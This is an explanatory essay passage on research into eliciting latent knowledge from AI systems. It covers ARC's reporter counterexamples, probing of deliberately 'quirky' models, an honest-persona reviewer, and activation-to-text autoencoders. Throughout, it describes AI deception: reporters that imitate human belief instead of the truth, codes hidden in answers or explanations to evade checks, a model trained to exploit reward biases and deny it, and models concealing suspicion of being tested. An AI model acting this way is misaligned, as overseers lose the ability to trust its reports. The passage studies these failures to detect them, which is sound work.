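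**Inconsistent answers.** The human simulator's answers can each look reasonable but look odd as a set. Suppose that, for a certain range of plans, the vault has a 1 per cent chance of stopping a robber and a 1 per cent chance of tampering with the camera. Some of the plans repeatedly access one part of the computer's memory. The predictor takes into account that this corrupts the camera, and puts the chance of tampering at 49 per cent. People notice the memory access but think it unimportant, so they still put the chance at 1 per cent.

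For these plans, the predictor gives the diamond about a 50 per cent chance of looking safe. When it does look safe, the human simulator rates it about equally likely that the vault stopped the robber or that something tampered with the camera. Across all the plans with this memory access, it therefore reports a 25 per cent chance of tampering and a 25 per cent chance that the diamond is safe, but almost no chance of both. If the two were independent, both would happen about 6 per cent of the time. The direct translator reports no such link in this example, so trainers could penalise reporters for such strange correlations.

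A dishonest reporter could learn to start from the simulator's answers and adjust them until they no longer contained suspicious correlations. The right adjustments depend on where people's expectations are wrong, and extracting that information from the full predictor would take a lot of computation. The breaker therefore supposes that a model of intermediate size exists. If the human model of the world has size N, the intermediate model 2N and the predictor 10¹²N, the reporter can run the intermediate model many times and still use less computation than the translator. Christiano and colleagues called this argument "very far from watertight", and thought some consistency check might well give honesty a large advantage.

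Strategies that fail in the worst case may still be useful. If ARC had to deal with a powerful AI at short notice, it would train many reporters with different data and penalties, and treat a plan as dangerous if even one of them reported tampering. A human simulator doesn't report tampering that people can't see, so a few reporters that warn of tampering would deserve more trust than a majority that don't.

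### The 2022 prize

In January and February 2022, ARC invited the public to play the builder, who proposes training strategies. To win, a proposal had to handle every counterexample ARC had listed and force ARC to come up with a new one. ARC also listed nine features that a breaker could combine into a counterexample. For example, the predictor could be arbitrarily large, and tampering could be so complete that no later action would expose it. ARC suspected that better data alone could not solve the problem, and it held proposals that relied on better data to a higher standard.

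*ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) awarded $70,000 to eight people from an early round of 30 proposals. *ELK prize results* reports that by the end of the contest ARC had received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 in total. ARC had a new counterexample for each of the main families of winning proposals, so a prize did not mean that a proposal worked. ARC had offered up to $50,000 for an especially promising new idea, but no prize exceeded $20,000.

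The largest group of winning proposals rewarded the reporter for being useful to another AI. The direct translator's answers contain information about what is really happening, so they should help a second model, for instance in guessing the predictor's internal state. The human simulator's answers contain only what people could have inferred from the footage.

A dishonest reporter can get around this by hiding messages in its answers. It might use "the diamond is in the vault" to convey one thing to the other model and "the vault contains the diamond" to convey another. It can also give coded answers to questions on which people have no opinion. ARC thought a reporter could almost always hide messages in such ways, so proposals vulnerable to this received only an honourable mention.

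The winning versions blocked the easy ways to pass a hidden message by limiting the reporter to a few possible answers and requiring those answers to be consistent with one another. In ARC's new counterexample, the reporter hides the message in facts that the footage leaves open. It might describe events on the far side of the Moon in whatever way suits its code, because none of its other answers depend on them. Trainers could exclude questions about the Moon, but where tampering is possible, the footage also leaves many relevant facts open, including whether any tampering took place. Encoding a message in a consistent story about such facts could take a lot of computation, and ARC acknowledged that assuming an efficient method was a substantial further pessimistic assumption.

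Another family of strategies trains a sequence of reporters for increasingly powerful predictors. When the predictor is very simple, the direct translator may be the easiest reporter to learn. Each later reporter must differ only slightly from the one before. Updating a direct translator should require a smaller change than replacing it with a human simulator, so honesty would persist. Many machine-learning researchers similarly hope that a model that becomes honest early in training will stay honest.

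ARC's counterexample is a predictor that learns a second method of prediction. In the Game of Life, it might begin by tracking cells and later start tracking whole moving objects too, averaging the two forecasts. The predictor can change smoothly by giving the new method a tiny weight at first, but the reporter needs a complete set of new dictionary entries before it can translate the new method at all. If those entries took 10,000 bits and a human simulator took 1,000, adding the simulator would be the smaller change. The resulting reporter might answer honestly about what the predictor works out with the old method and imitate human answers about the rest.

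### Labelling the evaluator

Some entrants proposed training the model on judgments from increasingly careful evaluators and hoping that it would extrapolate to the truth. The model might instead learn to imitate an evaluator slightly better than any in the data, who could still miss some tampering. Labelling each example with its evaluator's quality helps, because the model then has to learn how judgments change with quality. After training, people can ask for judgments of a higher quality than they could supply.

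The Alignment Research Center objected that the model may learn to define the labels by how people actually produced the data. A label that no real evaluator could have earned would then have no meaning for the model, which might treat it as a mistake.

Harris and colleagues used a method of this kind, evaluation-conditioned training, in their experiment on one-digit sums. The training labels gave the evaluator's suggestibility as 33 to 100 per cent, and the label in the final test was 0 per cent. On average, correct labels more than halved the rate at which the model wrongly agreed with users, though in some runs the model never learned to use them. Randomly shuffled labels barely changed the rate, so the improvement came from the information in the labels and not from the extra text.

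Even this modest success relied partly on a test that nobody could run for a theft that leaves no trace. During training, Harris and colleagues chose which version of the model to keep by testing it on a label of 17 per cent, which was also outside the training range.

Their other experiment trained a model on labelled political writing with four different slants, then asked it to write for an unbiased evaluator. The model was even-handed in 64.8 per cent of cases, compared with 49.8 per cent for a model trained without the labels. The original model, before this training, was even-handed in 82 per cent of cases, so the labels prevented a little under half of the decline.

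Harris and colleagues also discuss whether a model will discount an implausible label. They expect it to take such labels seriously to some extent, but are uncertain. I think ARC's objection stands, because an evaluator who can see through undetectable tampering is harder to imagine than one who is never swayed by a user.

### ARC's odds

Despite the counterexamples, when ARC published its report it thought several of the penalties could handle the simplest human simulators, and it was no longer sure that the problem had a fundamental obstacle. ARC was most excited about examining why a reporter's answers fit together. If the direct translator says that the diamond is there at 10 minutes and at 11 minutes, the answers agree because the predictor links the two facts, whereas the human simulator's answers agree because it searches for a story that people would find consistent. Trainers who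 could trace these reasons could reward the right one, but ARC could not say precisely what counted as a reason.

The Alignment Research Center went further in this direction when it later released a paper on how to formalise the presumption of independence, which is roughly the practice of treating things as unrelated until one finds a connection. It called this problem central to its approach to ELK. In *Returning to ARC*, the center's executive director described the aim as finding mechanistic explanations of what neural networks do and using them to detect misalignment.

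In 2021, Christiano put the chance that ELK can be solved in the worst case at perhaps 50 per cent, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25 per cent. Not all of his co-authors shared these estimates.

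## Can looking inside a model reveal what it knows but does not say?

ARC's work on reporters was theoretical and concerned an imaginary predictor, but other researchers have built simple reporters for real language models. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. If the model has computed that a statement is false, its activations may encode this even when it then labels the statement true.

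### Probing for truth

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations and outputs a score. People usually train one on statements they have labelled true or false, which brings back the problem of mistaken labels. Burns and colleagues (2022) tried to do without labels by searching for a probe whose probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to about one. They added a term to the training objective to stop the probe from giving 0.5 every time. A probe meets both requirements if, for example, it gives "Paris is in France" 0.95 and "Paris is not in France" 0.05.

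Farquhar and colleagues (2023) objected that a search for consistent features can find features other than knowledge. A person's beliefs are usually consistent too, so a human simulator, which reports what a person would believe, could also pass the consistency test.

To test probes against a known answer, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to make systematic errors when the prompt contained the name "Bob" and to answer correctly when it contained "Alice". In the addition task, for example, when "Bob" is in the prompt, the model accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, so it labels 34 + 25 = 69 as true. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 tasks, producing 96 quirky models.

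In the main test, they trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied them to the hardest quarter of Bob's. They scored each probe by how often it ranks a true item above a false one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and then calculated

share of the gap recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A probe trained on Bob's wrong answers averaged 0.53, which is the floor, and a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts averaged 0.87, which is the ceiling. The best method recovered 75 per cent of the gap between them, a score of about 0.79. It recovered 89 per cent when the test questions were no harder than the training ones.

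In Alice's prompts, the right answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe could have learned to detect either. In Bob's prompts, most probes tracked the right answer, especially those reading the middle layers. Probes on later layers were less reliable, perhaps because the model is by then preparing its output. This fits ARC's idea of penalising a reporter for relying on what the predictor computes late.

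The search without labels did worse, recovering 54 per cent of the gap when run on Alice's easy questions but only 15 per cent when run on Alice's and Bob's questions together. One would expect this if the search sometimes finds another consistent feature instead, as Farquhar and colleagues warned.

These results show that a model can hold the right answer internally while giving a wrong one, and that a probe trained only on easy, honest cases can often find the right one. But the probe only had to avoid following a crude rule the experimenters had added. A human simulator would be much harder to tell apart from an honest reporter.

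### An honest second persona

A probe gives only a score, so Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, tried to turn the model under investigation into a reporter that could explain its judgments. They add a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, which stays off while the model answers a user. They then switch the adapter on and prompt the model to review its answer and finish with "pass" or "fail". Training the adapter cannot change the model's ordinary answers, because the adapter is off when the model writes them.

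Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the example reviews. It had access to a model's responses to the same task under a neutral instruction and under one that encouraged misbehaviour, such as an instruction not to upset the user. Someone reading only the answer would lack this evidence.

Dietz and colleagues tested the method on a version of Llama-3.3-70B that other researchers had trained to exploit invented biases in its reward and to deny doing so. One such bias favors answers that give the populations of countries in brackets. Half of the test answers exploited one of these biases.

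| Reviewer | Biased answers caught | Clean answers passed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The altered model, adapter off | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Ordinary Llama-3.3-70B | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| Honest persona | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| Honest persona limited to the original activations | 78.0% | 91.5% | 84.8% |

The abstract contrasts the 96 per cent with a baseline of "near 0%", but a reviewer that never reports anything scores 50 per cent on the same measure. Ordinary Llama is a better comparison. It was never trained on the invented biases and still reaches 72 per cent from clues in the text.

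The remaining gain is good evidence that the persona does more than imitate Claude's reviews. None of its training examples contained the invented biases, yet in one review it explained that it had mentioned populations because its reward model favoured doing so.

It is less clear whether the persona reports why the model wrote a particular answer. The best version rereads the whole conversation with the adapter on, so it does not see exactly the activations that produced the answer. When Dietz and colleagues restricted it to those activations, the average fell to 85 or 87 per cent, depending on the training data. The persona may partly be recognising biases that the model learned about earlier, as an outside reader could with a list of them. The figures are also somewhat inflated, because Dietz and colleagues trained each version once and reported the best of two to four prompts.

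### Putting activations into words

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start from activations without saying what to look for. They make two further copies of the model. The verbaliser V turns an activation h into a short text, and the reconstructor R tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training reduces

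average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

which is the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. By the end of training, the rebuilt activations captured 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the originals.

This objective does not require the text to be true, or even readable. The text stays readable largely because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both copies on summaries written by another model. Without that step, some early runs produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved.

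There is some evidence that the explanations capture what drives a model's behaviour. In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, with a system prompt showing that even numbers earned a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the reward did appear in the explanations. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in an explanation, rebuilt the activation from the edited text, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model gave odd numbers much more often, and a random change of the same kind had less effect.

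The method has also helped with auditing. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 a hidden motive to exploit invented reward biases, and had an AI agent look for the motive. When the agent had no access to the data that implanted the motive, it succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts with the method's explanations and in less than 3 per cent without them.

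The explanations also suggest that Claude often suspects it is being tested without saying so. They contained signs of this suspicion on 26 per cent of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in less than 1 per cent of real conversations. Nobody can check these figures against what the model believes, so the researchers could only check that they moved in the expected direction, for instance by falling when test prompts became more realistic. The method can also miss suspicion. In a test that gives the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, it detected suspicion less often than the model openly wrote about it.

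It can also invent things. An explanation of a rhyme about a rabbit included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. Claims were more reliable when they concerned general themes rather than specifics, or when they recurred at several points in a text, but the rate of false claims did not fall during training. People can check a claim about the text against the text, but they can't check a claim about the model's reasoning this way.

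### Could the explanations carry hidden messages?

I think natural language autoencoders closely resemble the 2022 prize proposals that rewarded a reporter for being useful to another AI. Both reward text that helps a second model work out the first model's internal state, so the verbaliser too might learn to pass the information in code.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a hidden code in the verbaliser's explanations by paraphrasing them, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, and the drop in quality did not grow over training. If the verbaliser had encoded much information in its choice of words, these changes should have destroyed it. The researchers still think that enough training would probably produce a hidden code.

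Their tests do not rule out the subtler code that ARC described, in which the reporter conveys a message through its choice of which claims to make. Such a code would survive translation, because a false statement about the far side of the Moon means the same in French. Something mildly similar happens in the experiments. When a text concerns Korean royal records, the verbaliser may name a source that the text never mentions, and the name still helps the reconstructor identify the subject. On average, deleting false claims related to the subject harmed reconstruction more than deleting unrelated false claims. Training can therefore reward informative false statements, even if they are not deliberate.

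Developers want such tools partly because a model's written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic now uses tools that put activations into words in some of its production monitors, but its interpretability team does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

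In the experiments with the clearest results, the experimenters had planted the secrets themselves. They knew the correct sums and the invented biases, so they could tell when a tool had succeeded. But ELK is about cases where nobody has the answer, like a theft that leaves no trace. The planted secrets were also easy to state in ordinary language, so finding them provides little evidence about ontology mismatch.

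### Asking whether a prediction holds for its usual reason

One of ARC's ideas avoids translation. In the SmartVault, the predictor normally predicts that the camera will show the diamond because the diamond stays on the pedestal and the camera works. Suppose the owner could explain those normal forecasts in terms of the predictor's computation. If the predictor also forecasts a picture of the diamond for a new plan, the owner could then check whether the same explanation accounts for that forecast.

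If the plan alters the camera feed, the picture will show the diamond whether or not it is there, so the usual explanation for the picture fails. The owner can reject the plan without knowing what went wrong or having a word for it. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. False alarms are a problem, because a new and better lock might also protect the diamond in an unusual way.

Mallen and colleagues tested a simple statistical anomaly detector. They recorded the outputs of probes in every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far new outputs departed from that pattern. The detector distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of 0.95. But it measured only how unusual the outputs were, so it couldn't show why the model gave its answer. Every dishonest case also had a different name in the prompt, which may have made detection easier.

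By 2026 the idea was no longer central to ARC's work. One ARC researcher's account lists it as optional and "mostly on the back burner". Nobody has turned the notion of a good result "for the right reasons" into a precise mathematical conjecture.

### ARC's plan in 2026

Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026. Its current plan is to explain how a network works well enough to predict what it will do outside training, and then to train against any bad behaviour that the explanation predicts:

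1. Monitor training and record structure as it forms in the network.
2. Use that record to estimate how the network will behave on a given range of inputs, including how often it would do something catastrophic.
3. Add the estimate to the loss function, the quantity that training tries to reduce, and train the network until the estimate is acceptably low.

Ordinary testing is poor at finding rare failures. If a model fails catastrophically on one input in a billion, a million random tests will miss the failure 99.9 per cent of the time. Testing can also miss a model that tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. Understanding why it tells the truth in training could let us predict that it will stop when it believes training is over.

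Such an estimate must not assume that untested cases resemble tested ones. ARC's example concerns the average score of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion, where a number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. If someone checks 1,000 numbers and finds that 520 score +1 and 480 score −1, the scores add up to 40, so ordinary sampling estimates the average at 40/1,000, or 0.04. ARC's kind of estimate starts by presuming that the +1s and −1s balance and that one number's score is no evidence about another's. It therefore counts the surplus of 40 only among the numbers already checked and gives an average of 40/2³⁰, which is almost zero.

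That presumption might be wrong. ARC's claim is that if it were, there would be a reason, and someone could add that reason to the estimate. Christiano describes the whole plan as resting on two bets of this kind:

- **Everything a computation does has a good explanation.** Mathematicians and physicists generally expect to find a reason for a surprising pattern, and Christiano thinks it very likely that the same holds for neural networks.
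- **Finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour.** Gradient descent finds the behaviour, and a similar search would have to find the explanation. Christiano puts the chance of this at less than even.

He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. His 2021 odds were about whether ELK has a worst-case solution, so the new figure does not directly update them. He thinks the work is still worth doing because there is a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing methods of alignment and control will stop working before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He also thinks that if ARC's approach is going to fail, there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

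ARC can already estimate the average output of networks with random weights more efficiently than by sampling. Trained networks are harder because training gives them structure that random ones lack. ARC's researcher says that ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure to find good small examples would be "a huge red flag". I think this is the most useful evidence about the plan so far, and it is not encouraging.

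### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi worked on this agenda at ARC until January 2025 and left because he had become very sceptical of it. He later put the chance that the ambitious version would work at about zero. ARC publicised his criticisms on its blog and replied to several of them in 2026.

He worried most about facts that have no explanation inside the network. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because that is what its training data contained, and an explanation of the model has to include this as a brute fact. But if brute facts are allowed, "the model behaves well whenever we ask it to" might count as one, and the explanation would fail to reveal a model that was only pretending to be well-behaved.

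ARC replied that it now accepts brute facts only about the data and tries to explain everything the network computes. It also prefers simple facts, such as "Obama follows Barack", which takes very little information to state. The claim that a particular model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself. This reply answers the objection in principle if ARC can separate facts about the data from facts about the network. ARC has not yet tested this, but intends to once it can explain networks in purely computational settings.

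Matolcsi also doubted that a search for explanations would focus on the right things. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory connecting them. A search that rewards deeper explanations might waste resources rediscovering gravity and never reach the facts that would expose deception. ARC had no solution in 2025. It now plans to learn one explanation of roughly the same size as the model, and to have the estimator work out unimportant details as needed. ARC still has to decide which facts about the outside world to include, and hopes to choose roughly those the model has learned.

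Another objection is that explanations that appeal to goals can fail to distinguish real success from faked success. People expect food on a shop's shelves because the staff are competent and stocking shelves is their job. In the SmartVault, the corresponding explanation is that the AI is competent and its goal is for the camera to show the diamond. That is equally true whether the AI guards the diamond or fakes the picture. The same problem arises if the AI builds a second AI to do the work, as in Shimi's example.

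ARC largely conceded the case of the second AI. The first AI may not know whether the AI it built is aligned, so explaining the first cannot show whether the second is aligned. ARC aims to show how to align the systems people train now, and makes no promise about the systems those will build.
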